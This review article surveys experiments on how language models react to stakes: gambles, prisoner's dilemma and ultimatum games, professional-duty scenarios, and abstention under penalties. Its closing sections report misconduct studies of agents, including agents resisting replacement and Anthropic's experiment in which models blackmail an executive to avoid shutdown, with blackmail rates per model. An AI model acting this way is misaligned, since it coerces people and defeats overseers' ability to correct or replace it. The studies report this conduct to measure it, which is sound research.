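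But the older models could usually calculate the expected value. The team had two other models classify the written reasoning behind more than 13,000 choices that went against expected value. For most of the models tested, old and new, at least 93 per cent of these replies stated an expected value, and it was rarely wrong. The older models more often stated it and then chose on the basis of the story instead. Among choices that followed expected value, the share of replies that ignored the story rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6. If the written reasoning is a fair guide, the change between generations was in how much weight the models gave the calculated value.

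Rules other than maximising expected value can also produce steady answers. When the bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, models refused the gamble at prices far from the expected value, but changes of wording hardly affected their answers. Answers shifted several times as much when the bad outcome was just a quantity, such as lower revenue. The researchers tentatively suggest that models are steady whenever one rule clearly applies, whichever rule it is. The flips for dollars are also evidence against a simple explanation based on calculation. GPT-5.6 was almost perfectly steady at 20 tokens, but it didn't maximise expected value at $10 million, even though the prompt stated the expected value.

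A different method leaves no room for written calculation. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments by producing a single token, such as "A" or "B". Before a model produces a token it gives every candidate a score, and the gap between the scores for A and B determines the odds:

P(A) / P(B) = exp[(score of A − score of B) / τ]

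Here τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more or less random. For models with public weights, the researchers could read the gap directly instead of inferring it from hundreds of choices. All twelve models were cautious, which fits the idea that neutrality comes from calculating. But the investments also differed from the coin flips, so the comparison is only suggestive.

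Buchanan and Foster found that the models almost always ranked investments consistently and preferred a higher return at the same risk, but the strength of their preferences was less reliable. Moving an option to another position or adding a third option that nobody should want could change the gap between the scores. With τ set to 1, increasing the gap by 0.5 raises the probability of choosing A from 50 to 62 per cent if the model was indifferent, but only from 99.3 to 99.6 per cent if the gap was already 5. These changes in layout can therefore affect an experiment on stakes most when the model is near indifference, which is where a certainty equivalent is measured.

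Attitudes to risk may still carry over from one kind of task to another. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people tasks in drone navigation, hospital triage and investment. Participants first judged how dangerous the situation was and then chose how cautiously to act, which distinguishes those who didn't notice a danger from those who noticed it and carried on. The researchers then estimated how bold each participant was overall and how sharply their caution increased with the danger they perceived.

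Five of the six models ranked in the same order of overall boldness on all three tasks. Grok 4 was the exception, as the boldest model with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. With Grok included, the drone ranking did not agree reliably with the ranking on either of the other tasks. Leaving out one model of six after seeing the results is a weak basis for a general claim, although perfect agreement among the remaining five would be unlikely by chance. The models did not keep the same order across tasks on the other measure, how sharply a model reacts to danger. Perceived danger isn't identical to stakes, but this measure is more relevant to an experiment on stakes than overall boldness is. We could not tell from a model's general caution how much more cautious it becomes when more could go wrong.

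### When a change of units changes cooperation

A sensible person may become more cautious as a gamble grows, so when a model does the same with coin flips, it is hard to tell whether it is reacting to the importance of the stakes or just to larger numerals. Han and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which multiplying every penalty by the same number should not have affected a player who cared only about the penalties. Five models each played against copies of themselves in 10,000 ten-round games, with prompts in five languages. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of cooperative moves across the ten payoff scales.

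| Model | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 | 0.910 | 0.636 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 | 0.680 | 0.243 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.682 | 0.872 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.399 | 0.494 | 0.095 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.371 | 0.452 | 0.081 |

The gap between a model's highest and lowest cooperation rates would be positive even if the scale of the penalties had no effect, so the researchers shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. For every model, the real gap was larger than almost all the shuffled ones. Grok mostly betrayed its partner when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary. Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew, and Claude's cooperation dipped and then recovered. Six of the ten pairs of models moved in broadly opposite directions, so the average of the five curves has a gap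 of only 0.154 and doesn't describe any of the models well.

The penalties also changed the effect of instructions. Each player was told that it was either "cooperative" or "selfish". At the two smallest scales, where no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when they were told they were selfish. Gemini did so by 46 percentage points, but at the larger scales it cooperated 22 points more when told it was cooperative. Qwen and Grok cooperated more at every scale when told they were selfish. The researchers don't know why. An experiment with only one set of penalties could have led to the opposite conclusion about whether the instruction worked.

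Other games allow a direct comparison with people. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran this game in villages in Northeast India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller share of it and the other players became less willing to reject low offers. One likely reason is that rejecting even a small share of 20,000 rupees means giving up a lot of money.

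*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) gave the same instructions to ten mostly older models and added a sum of 200,000 rupees. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the sum grew. Its average offer was 2 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for people. Opus 4.1 matched the human average at 20 per cent, but its offers rose and fell with the size of the sum. GPT-5.1 offered 45 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 offered 4 per cent, most often a single rupee. The instructions, which came from the original experiment, pointed out that the smallest possible offer would earn the most if the other player wanted only money, so a low offer may just mean that the model followed that suggestion.

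The models also played the *dictator game*, where the second player can't reject the offer. A proposer who worries about rejection should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game, but five of the ten models offered more in the dictator game. If these models weren't responding to the threat of rejection, they can't have been responding to the larger sum they would lose from it as the stakes rose, so changes in their offers need some other explanation.

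In an earlier experiment by the same economists, the order of the games created an apparent effect of stakes. *Homo-silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2025) repeated a Japanese study in which students had cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma as the amount at stake rose from 100 to 200 to 400 yen. Four models saw all three amounts in one prompt. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always betrayed their partner, whatever the amount. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated slightly more at 400 yen than at 100, unlike the students. But all the models except DeepSeek-R1 cooperated most in the first game and least in the last. These three models therefore seemed to cooperate less at higher stakes when the amounts rose through the prompt, as the students had, and more at higher stakes when the amounts fell.

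### Imitation, trained caution or numerals

Models might react to payoffs because they learned from people's writing and imitate them. This would explain why the four frontier models became more cautious with larger sums, as people do, and why several models were most careful with a person's tokens. A statistical analysis by Polachek and colleagues also fits this explanation. In it, most models offered a smaller share as the sum grew, though the effect was weaker than in people and rarely steady from one sum to the next.

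Models match people less well in closer comparisons. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared GPT-4o and o1-mini with people in a series of lotteries and found both models more cautious than the people. The models' choices differed more from the participants' when the prompts were in Chinese, which was closer to the participants' everyday language. If the models were reproducing how these people talk about risk, Chinese prompts should have made their choices more similar.

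The clearest test of imitation changes a gamble in a way that should affect people and calculators differently. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, used the St. Petersburg game, in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value:

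½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The St. Petersburg game has an infinite expected value, but people will pay only a few dollars to play it. Language models apparently behave similarly. At the more random of two temperature settings, 26 of 28 models named a finite price, with a median of $10. Huang and colleagues then capped the game at 20 flips, which makes its expected value $21, and at the same setting 26 of the 28 models gave prices that tracked that figure. Many models had therefore raised their price for a game that can never pay more than the original and sometimes pays less. A person who was wary of the first game would have no reason to do this. A model would behave this way if it repeated a familiar human answer when the expected value was infinite and calculated the expected value when it was finite. The researchers decided in advance what would count as a human-like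 reaction, so their labels depend on that judgement, but the higher price for a worse game is odd however the reactions are labelled.

Post-training is another possible cause, because it rewards assistants for being careful. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested this by taking Mistral 7B, a small model with little training as an assistant, and training it further on examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The original mostly described itself as neutral about risk, whereas the new version called itself risk-averse in 98 per cent of its answers. Both versions then decided how much of a sum to stake on an even chance of doubling it or losing it. The new version staked less, and significantly so as the sums grew. Telling it to love risk did not easily undo the change.

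This is the best causal evidence of the three, because the two versions differed only in their additional training. It shows that such training can produce caution that matters more at higher stakes, but not that it did so in the frontier models. OpenAI's models and Llama 4 had all been through post-training, yet OpenAI's moved towards neutrality from one generation to the next and Llama 4 stayed flat from $10 to $10 million. Training can also push a model in any direction the developer chooses, as Buchanan and Foster showed by training one to match preset attitudes to risk. Huang and colleagues found that instruction training often lowered the prices several models gave for the St. Petersburg game but didn't alter most of their reactions to changed rules. To test the explanation for Claude or GPT-5.6, researchers would need to run the same coin flips on versions of the model saved before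 and after post-training.

A third possibility is that the models react to the numbers as text. This fits the prisoner's dilemma results best, because changing the stakes in such games tends to shift people's choices modestly and in one direction, while the models' choices shifted a lot and in opposite directions. Most of the change came at or below the original penalties, where the prompt contained decimals such as 0.02 and 0.06. These are rarer in writing than 2 and 6, and models split them into different tokens. Han and colleagues also consider the other two explanations, as well as the effect of the story and the instructions, which stayed the same size while the penalties shrank. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They suggest describing the outcomes only by rank, from best to worst, to test whether numbers affect the choices at all.

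There is less evidence about how numerals affect the coin flips. Mikaelson and colleagues repeated some small gambles with dollars replaced by tokens. Six of the eight models they could compare gave the same answers, but Llama and Kimi were closer to neutral with tokens, so the word "dollars" itself affected those two. Because that test changed the unit but kept the number, it would be more informative about stakes to offer the same flip once in dollars and once in cents. A model that responds to the value of the money should have the same premium both times, while one that responds to the size of the numerals should be more cautious about 1,000 cents than about $10.

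## Questions and advice where an error costs more or less

Some professional duties stay the same whatever is at stake, so they allow a stricter test than gambles, where becoming more cautious as the stakes rise isn't clearly a mistake. A doctor should normally answer a patient's direct question truthfully, whether the truth is mildly disappointing or life-changing. If a model tells the truth in one case and hides it in the other, at least one of its answers is wrong.

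*ContextAdapt* is based on duties like this. The researchers used 24 codes and standards from medicine, law, finance and national security to work out what each profession requires on honesty, confidentiality and autonomy. Autonomy here covers both a client's right to decide and a professional's independence from pressure. They wrote 18 basic scenarios in eight versions each, 144 in all. The versions differed in whether the stakes were low or high, whether the text named the profession, and whether the model had to make the decision or advise someone else.

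Some professional rules depend on severity. For example, a doctor may break a patient's confidence to prevent serious harm. The researchers therefore kept the low-stakes and high-stakes versions on the same side of every such threshold, so that the same action was right in both.

Twelve models answered every scenario ten times, under instructions not to refuse or hand the decision back. Three language models judged whether the recommended action matched the professional rule. A match scored 1, a partial or hedged match 0.5 and a mismatch 0, and the median of the three scores counted. On this measure, the models acted appropriately 93.7 per cent of the time at high stakes and 83.4 per cent at low stakes. Naming the profession or giving the model a different role changed the score by only about one percentage point.

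Most of that difference comes from a minority of cases. The researchers compared each model's results at high and low stakes for every combination of profession and value, which also gives 144 comparisons. The gap was 20 points or less in 101 of them. The model did much better at high stakes in 38 and much better at low stakes in the other 5.

### Disclosing more as the consequences grow

The largest gaps reported for medicine go in both directions:

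| Model | Duty | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Honesty | 8.8% | 100% |
| Command A | Honesty | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty | 23.8% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Honesty | 35.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Confidentiality | 92.5% | 30.0% |
| Command A | Confidentiality | 96.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Confidentiality | 100% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Confidentiality | 100% | 73.8% |
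| Llama 4 Scout | Confidentiality | 87.2% | 67.9% |

In the honesty scenarios, where the right action was to tell the patient something, Llama 3.1 70B always did so when leaving it out could have serious consequences, and rarely when the consequences looked minor. In the confidentiality scenarios, the right action was to keep a secret, and ten of the twelve models did this less reliably when the stakes were high.

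Both kinds of error fit a single tendency to disclose more as the consequences become more severe. Disclosing more is right when a patient is owed the truth but wrong when a patient is owed confidentiality. Command A and Gemma 2 27B made both errors. If high stakes had made the models follow professional rules more carefully, they should have improved at both telling the truth and keeping confidences.

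A researcher who measured only length and tone could easily have missed this, because a long, grave answer can accompany either decision. They might have found the same change in both sets of scenarios and concluded that the models were taking patients more seriously. The reasons a model gives are also a loose guide to what it does. In a separate set of 107 scenarios, Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted appropriately about equally often (95.9 and 97.0 per cent), but Gemma cited the relevant professional rule in 25.6 per cent of its answers, compared with 76.9 per cent for Gemini.

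The tendency to disclose also appeared outside medicine. In the legal scenarios, Gemini scored 100 per cent for honesty at high stakes and 19.7 per cent at low stakes. When the national-security scenarios concerned duties to individual people, the models were again more honest at high stakes (93.2 per cent, compared with 56.2 at low stakes) and worse at keeping secrets (81.0 per cent, compared with 95.9). But when the models acted as lawyers, they almost always kept clients' secrets. They scored 99.1 per cent overall for legal confidentiality, so even if every error came at high stakes, the score there was still about 98. This may be because lawyers' codes describe secrecy in nearly absolute terms, whereas medical codes allow more exceptions for serious harm.

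Another result would contradict the pattern if it were reliable. When the secrets belonged to an institution, such as an intelligence agency, the models protected them 88.2 per cent of the time at high stakes and only 9.9 per cent at low stakes. Two of the judges' scores showed this gap, but the third judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the same answers at 75.0 and 75.6 per cent. The researchers treat the result as an illustration and don't draw a general conclusion from it.

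The overall difference between high and low stakes is less fragile. It is between 9.2 and 11.3 points whichever judge we use, and between 7.1 and 12.3 if we leave out any one of the 18 basic scenarios. The evidence for the disclosure explanation is weaker, because those 18 scenarios cover twelve combinations of profession and value, an average of 1.5 each. Asking a model the same question ten times shows how it handles that scenario, but not whether it would handle another one the same way.

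No doctor, lawyer or other professional independently checked the scenarios or the researchers' reading of the rules. This matters most for medical confidentiality, where a model with a slightly lower threshold for "serious harm" than the researchers used would lose points for a decision that some doctors might defend. The models that judged the answers were also among those tested, and Command A scored its own answers about 7 points higher than its usual marking would predict.

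### When an answer is worth the risk

*ContextAdapt* told models not to refuse, but outside an experiment a model can decline to answer, and how often it should decline depends directly on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a correct answer gains *g* points, a wrong one loses *l*, and a refusal scores zero. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected score from answering is

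*p* · *g* − (1 − *p*) · *l*

Answering beats refusing when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* · (*g* + *l*) > *l*, so the model should answer only if

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

Suppose a correct answer in the pharmacy quiz gains 4 points and a wrong one loses 1. The threshold for answering is then 1/5, or 20 per cent. If the question has four options, even a random guess is right 25 per cent of the time, so the model should always answer. If a correct answer to the nurse gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, the threshold rises to 8/9, or about 89 per cent. A model that is 70 per cent sure of the dose should therefore answer the quiz question, for an expected gain of 2.5 points, but decline to answer the nurse, because answering would lose 1.7 points on average.

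The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain, so multiplying both by a thousand does not change it, as with the penalties in the prisoner's dilemma. We can therefore write the same rule in several ways. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses gains and losses that add up to 1, so a gain of 0.15 and a loss of 0.85 give a threshold of 85 per cent. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give partial credit for a refusal. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal 0.75, the model should answer when its confidence is above 75 per cent. The threshold is the same when a correct answer gains 1 point, an error loses 3 and a refusal scores 0.

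Refusing can have a cost too. A nurse who gets no answer has to find a pharmacist, and the patient waits. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, include this by charging *c* points for refusing a question that has an answer. With the gain set to 1, the threshold becomes

(*l* − *c*) / (1 + *l*)

If an error loses 5 points, the confidence needed to justify answering is 83 per cent when refusals carry no penalty, but only 50 per cent when each needless refusal loses 2 points. So refusing everything is not a general solution, even when mistakes are serious.

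### How far models follow the rule

Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 factual questions. With a 1-point penalty for errors, all four scored a little higher when the prompt explained the scoring, and GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The models also refused more often as the penalty increased, but not nearly often enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four had negative averages, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

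In other experiments, models barely adjusted to the penalty for a wrong answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied that penalty from 0.1 to 100 points, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 9 to 99 per cent. Refusal rates stayed nearly flat, even on an exam so hard that most models got most questions wrong. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise describes frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind".

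It isn't clear why Kalai and colleagues saw larger changes in behavior. Their main prompts stated the threshold, so the models didn't have to calculate it, but a smaller test with penalties gave similar performance. The experiments also used different models and questions.

Wang and colleagues asked the models how confident they were, to test whether refusal rates stayed flat because the models couldn't tell when they were likely to be wrong. On the hard exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67 per cent, well below the minimum of at least 91 per cent needed to justify answering. But only about a quarter of its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence. When the researchers used each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer, the scores of all ten models improved. GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.69 to almost zero, on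 a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made a negligible difference.

The arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave several models from 2024 an extreme version of the problem in which a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused 6 to 42 per cent of the time. When the researchers presented the same payoffs as a bet on one of four boxes, the models refused 93 to 99 per cent of the time.

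The models could apparently work out whether to take a bet, but didn't do so while also answering a question. Using separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision raised scores when the penalty for errors was large. On medical exam questions where a correct answer gained 1 point and a wrong answer lost 8, the average score of six models was −0.62 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty, −0.57 when it did, and −0.16 with separate prompts. When the penalty was small, separate prompts lowered the score slightly.

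Models sometimes refused to answer because of the penalty alone. In a reply that Wu and colleagues reproduce, a model gives its confidence as 95 per cent but argues against answering, because a mistake would lose 8 points and the potential loss "outweighs the potential gain". The expected score from answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8, or 0.55, so answering was the right choice under the scoring rule.

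Models appear to use an internal confidence signal when they decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, first measured how confident four models were on 1,000 four-option questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. The models abstained more on questions where they had been less confident. In one model, the researchers also changed the signal directly, and the model abstained less when they raised it and more when they lowered it.

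This is compatible with the flat refusal rates because the rule requires both an estimate of *p* and a threshold that moves with the stakes. The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues is good evidence for the first part. They also varied the threshold by telling models to abstain below a given level of confidence, and abstentions rose as the threshold did. But Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions at a threshold of 10 per cent. With four options, the one a model considers most likely should have a probability of at least 25 per cent, so GPT-4o had no reason to abstain at that threshold.

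### A change of wording can matter more than the penalty

Moon's own experiment shows how easily we could mistake an effect of wording for an effect of stakes. Moon tested twelve versions of small open models, saved at different points in post-training, with prompts that stated a threshold of 75 per cent. Moon kept the questions the same and changed the instructions.

| Instruction | Questions refused |
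|---|---|
| The rule with a request to be brief | 9% |
| The rule in its original wording | 20% |
| The rule as points lost for an error | 24% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| The rule with "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

Two further paraphrases of the rule produced refusal rates of 10 and 35 per cent. Raising the threshold had much less effect. Going from 50 to 90 per cent lowered refusals by 0.8 percentage points with the line that offered "I abstain" and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should raise refusals.

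Refusals had little room to rise when the models already declined more than 90 per cent of the questions. But Moon also tested eight other open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Four of these refused between 38 and 66 per cent of the questions with the same line, and their refusals rose by 3.4 points at most. None of these models is at the frontier, so the models tested by Kalai and colleagues might behave differently.

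Individual decisions were also sometimes inconsistent. A model that refuses a question when it needs to be 50 per cent sure shouldn't answer it when it needs to be 90 per cent sure. In the worst of the twelve versions, decisions on 40 per cent of the questions conflicted in this way. The stricter threshold could also have changed the model's confidence, but there is no obvious reason why it would make a model more sure of a fact.

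To test whether poor estimates of *p* were to blame, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked them to either give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they answered ordinary questions without being given the probability, their refusals barely changed with the threshold.

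If one prompt asks a plain question and another adds both a heavy penalty and an option to abstain, a rise in refusals could come from the option rather than the penalty. A fair comparison keeps the option and the wording fixed and changes only the size of the penalty.

Some methods make refusals follow the stakes more closely. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability, and had a program apply the threshold. The models then answered 46 per cent of the questions at a threshold of 50 per cent, 17 per cent at 75 and 4 per cent at 90. The method depends on converting replies into probabilities accurately. When Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the results at the 75 per cent threshold were worse than refusing every question in one direction between the two sets.

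Training can help as well. *Honesty over Accuracy* rewarded models for correct answers and penalised wrong ones by different amounts, which produced models suited to different levels of risk. A separate model for each penalty worked better than one model that had to adjust. Moon trained a single model to follow stated thresholds. With the threshold at 75 per cent, it answered only 1 per cent of the questions, but when asked to reply in a few words, it answered more than 93 per cent. A user who asked for a shorter reply would have removed almost all of the model's caution without knowing it.

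### Judging the stakes from the question

Users rarely attach points to their questions, so a model asked about a dose or an algebra exercise has to judge for itself how bad a mistake would be. Lei and colleagues built a test of 15,000 questions to study this. Half have a verifiable answer, and the rest have something missing or false in them and call for a refusal, a correction or a request for more information. Language models repeatedly compared four questions at a time and picked the ones where a mistake would do the most and least harm, and the researchers turned these choices into a harm score for each question. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with one based on the judgements of 25 people.

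A model that answers more questions correctly can still score lower on this test. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75 per cent of the answerable questions, compared with 62 per cent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini identified 92 per cent of the questions that it should not have answered, compared with 62 per cent for GPT-5.6, and it made fewer serious mistakes. Overall, Gemini scored 0.82 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.73, out of a possible 1.

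The researchers also tried two additions to the prompt. One was a hint about refusing, and the other was an instruction to consider a question's potential risk before answering.

| Model | No addition | Hint about refusing | Instruction to consider risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.606 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.621 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.666 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.642 |

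The hint helped all four models. The instruction to consider risk helped two of them a good deal and made almost no difference to the others. These improvements may have little to do with severity, because half the questions called for a refusal, so a model could score higher by refusing more of those without judging the consequences. To show that a model had weighed the harm, the researchers would need to compare questions it was equally likely to get wrong and find that refusals rose most where an error would do the most harm.

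### Tips, threats and emotional appeals

The crudest way to raise the stakes is to tell the model that they are high. Users say that a task is very important to their career, promise the model a tip or threaten to shut it down, without changing the task itself. Li and colleagues popularised this in 2023 as EmotionPrompt. They added short emotional sentences to the prompts of several models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported relative improvements of 8 per cent on one set of tasks and 115 per cent on another. Relative improvements can look large when scores start low, since a rise from 4 points to 8.6 would be a gain of 115 per cent. Those models are now several generations old, and the result is mainly of historical interest.

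In a later study, a *Prompting Science Report* published in 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School offered models payment or threatened them before asking difficult multiple-choice questions. They asked each question many times because a model's answers can vary. Neither the offers nor the threats generally had a significant effect on overall accuracy. A particular prompt sometimes helped or hurt a great deal on individual questions, but the researchers found no way to predict which.

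Appeals can have more effect on writing, as they did in Zhou and Ackerman's competition. Outcomes that the models ranked highly had no such effect there, so the appeal may have worked as an instruction to write a fuller or more polished piece. Such an instruction can improve an essay but can't give the model facts it doesn't know.

Many appeals also contain instructions about style. "This is urgent" implies that the answer should be short, and "people are relying on you, so be thorough" implies that it should be long. If a model is brief after the first and wordy after the second, the difference shows that it follows instructions, but shows very little about how it treats urgency or reliance. To isolate the effect of a task's importance, an experimenter should leave out any hint about how the answer should look.

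Ordinary exam questions are a poor test of tips and threats. If a model must choose one of four options, its best choice is the one most likely to be correct, however serious a mistake would be. Higher stakes can improve its accuracy only if they make it work harder. If the model is allowed to refuse, the threshold rule predicts that tips and threats will have opposite effects. A tip for each correct answer increases *g*, so the model should guess more often, while a punishment for each wrong answer increases *l*, so it should refuse more often. If both only made the answers longer and more earnest, that would suggest the model was responding to the prompt's dramatic wording rather than to the payoffs.

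## Agents in serious scenarios, and the suspicion of being tested

Language models increasingly work as *agents*, using software to send emails, edit files or cancel alerts as well as answering questions. An agent's actions can show its main priority better than a serious tone can, because the agent must either follow an instruction or break it. But an experiment on misconduct usually needs a story with colleagues, deadlines and something to lose, and any sentence of that story may affect the result.

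In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) therefore varied twelve features of such stories separately. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, built eleven simulated work settings in which a model could do something the people in charge would not want. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a recommendation that it be discontinued. Six features were strategic, meaning that they gave a scheming agent a reason to change its behaviour. These included a threat of replacement and a conflict between the agent's goals and the company's. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions about working independently. The researchers set each feature at random for every run and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

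### Why changes are easier to interpret than rates

How often a model misbehaves depends heavily on the setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89 per cent of runs in one of the eleven settings and in none of 1,448 runs in another, so neither figure alone is a measure of the model's overall behaviour.

Even within one setting, the rate at which a model resists shutdown can have several explanations. If the model often resists, it may have a general tendency to protect itself, or the researchers may have found a story that could lead the model to do almost anything. Removing the threat of shutdown while keeping the rest of the story the same helps to distinguish the two. If the model rarely resists, it may put little weight on its own survival, or it may just be reluctant to interfere with any process that people have set up.

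Järviniemi and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature with a logistic regression, in which the probability of misconduct is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁ − *c*₂ − … − *c*₁₂))

*b* is the model's starting tendency to misbehave in that setting, and each *c* is the contribution of one feature. The odds of misconduct, P / (1 − P), are exp(*b*) × exp(*c*₁) × … × exp(*c*₁₂), so each feature multiplies the odds by its own factor. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1 to 2 per cent, from 33 to 50, or from 96 to 98. Measuring the effects in percentage points would be misleading, because a four-point rise multiplies the odds by about 5 if the rate starts at 1 per cent, but by only about 1.2 if it starts at 50.

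Because *b* accounts for how provocative each setting is, the researchers could compare the effect of a threat across settings with very different rates. But the formula assumes that each feature has the same effect regardless of the others. If a threat mattered only when the model also had a conflicting goal, the estimated effect would be an average of the cases with and without that goal.

### Circular analysis

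The researchers typically saw no misconduct in the first versions of the eleven settings, so they had to rewrite the settings to provoke it. Such rewriting is common in research on misconduct and can lead to *circular analysis*, where a researcher searches for a story that produces an effect and then treats the same story as a test of what caused it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experimenter writes twenty versions of a story in which the model faces replacement. The threat has no effect, and the model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time in every version. If the experimenter runs each version ten times, there is a 77 per cent chance that at least one will produce three or more cases of misconduct. The experimenter keeps that version, deletes the threat and runs it again. Misconduct will probably fall back towards one run in ten, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the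 model was protecting itself.

More runs would correct this error but not a related one. Some wordings do make a model misbehave for arbitrary reasons, and the experimenter finds them by searching through prompts that already contain the threat. Deleting the threat changes the wording, so misconduct can fall even if the threat's meaning had no effect on the model.

To reduce both problems, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their rewrites on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models, instead of tuning only the version they expected to be worst. This makes the comparison between features fairer, but the settings still aren't typical, because the researchers chose them for producing misconduct.

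### Goal conflict had more effect than consequences

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with the company's, telling it not to act against people's wishes, and telling it to work independently or to consult someone. Where goals and goal conflicts clearly affected a model in a given setting, they increased misconduct in 92 per cent of those cases. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. Overall, strategic features explained slightly more of the behaviour than other features, and the share they explained did not clearly rise or fall with the model's capability.

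More capable models reacted more strongly to goal conflict, although individual models varied a lot. The effect was especially large in the Claude 4.5 models, partly because of a setting where a user asks for an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. These models almost always did as the user asked when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked for clarification and left the email unsent. The researchers counted this as misconduct because time was short, but they think the explanation may be benign, since a tense disagreement is a good reason to check with the user.

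The scenarios varied whether the forbidden action would achieve its purpose, which comes close to a pure test of stakes. In some runs the action was pointless, for example because a colleague was independently checking the same files. A model that acted for the sake of the outcome should misbehave less in those runs, but the pointlessness had little effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond more to the prominent parts of a story than to the consequences of their actions. They also note that the models may have missed the clue that an action would fail, since it was subtler than the goal conflict, which often filled several paragraphs.

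### Blackmail and the verdict that a scenario is real

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025. Sixteen models each played an email agent at a fictional company. The agent learned from emails that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The researchers closed off the harmless options by implying that honest persuasion had failed and that the rest of the board was out of reach. In one version, the agent also had the goal of serving American interests, which conflicted with the company's new direction. Each rate below comes from 100 runs.

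| Model | Blackmail with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail with threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. They had tuned the story on two Claude models, which raises the problem of circular analysis. But the blackmail rate also fell from 80 per cent to zero in a model they had not tuned it on. Regression to the mean can hardly explain that, so something about the threat and the conflict mattered. These models are now old, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

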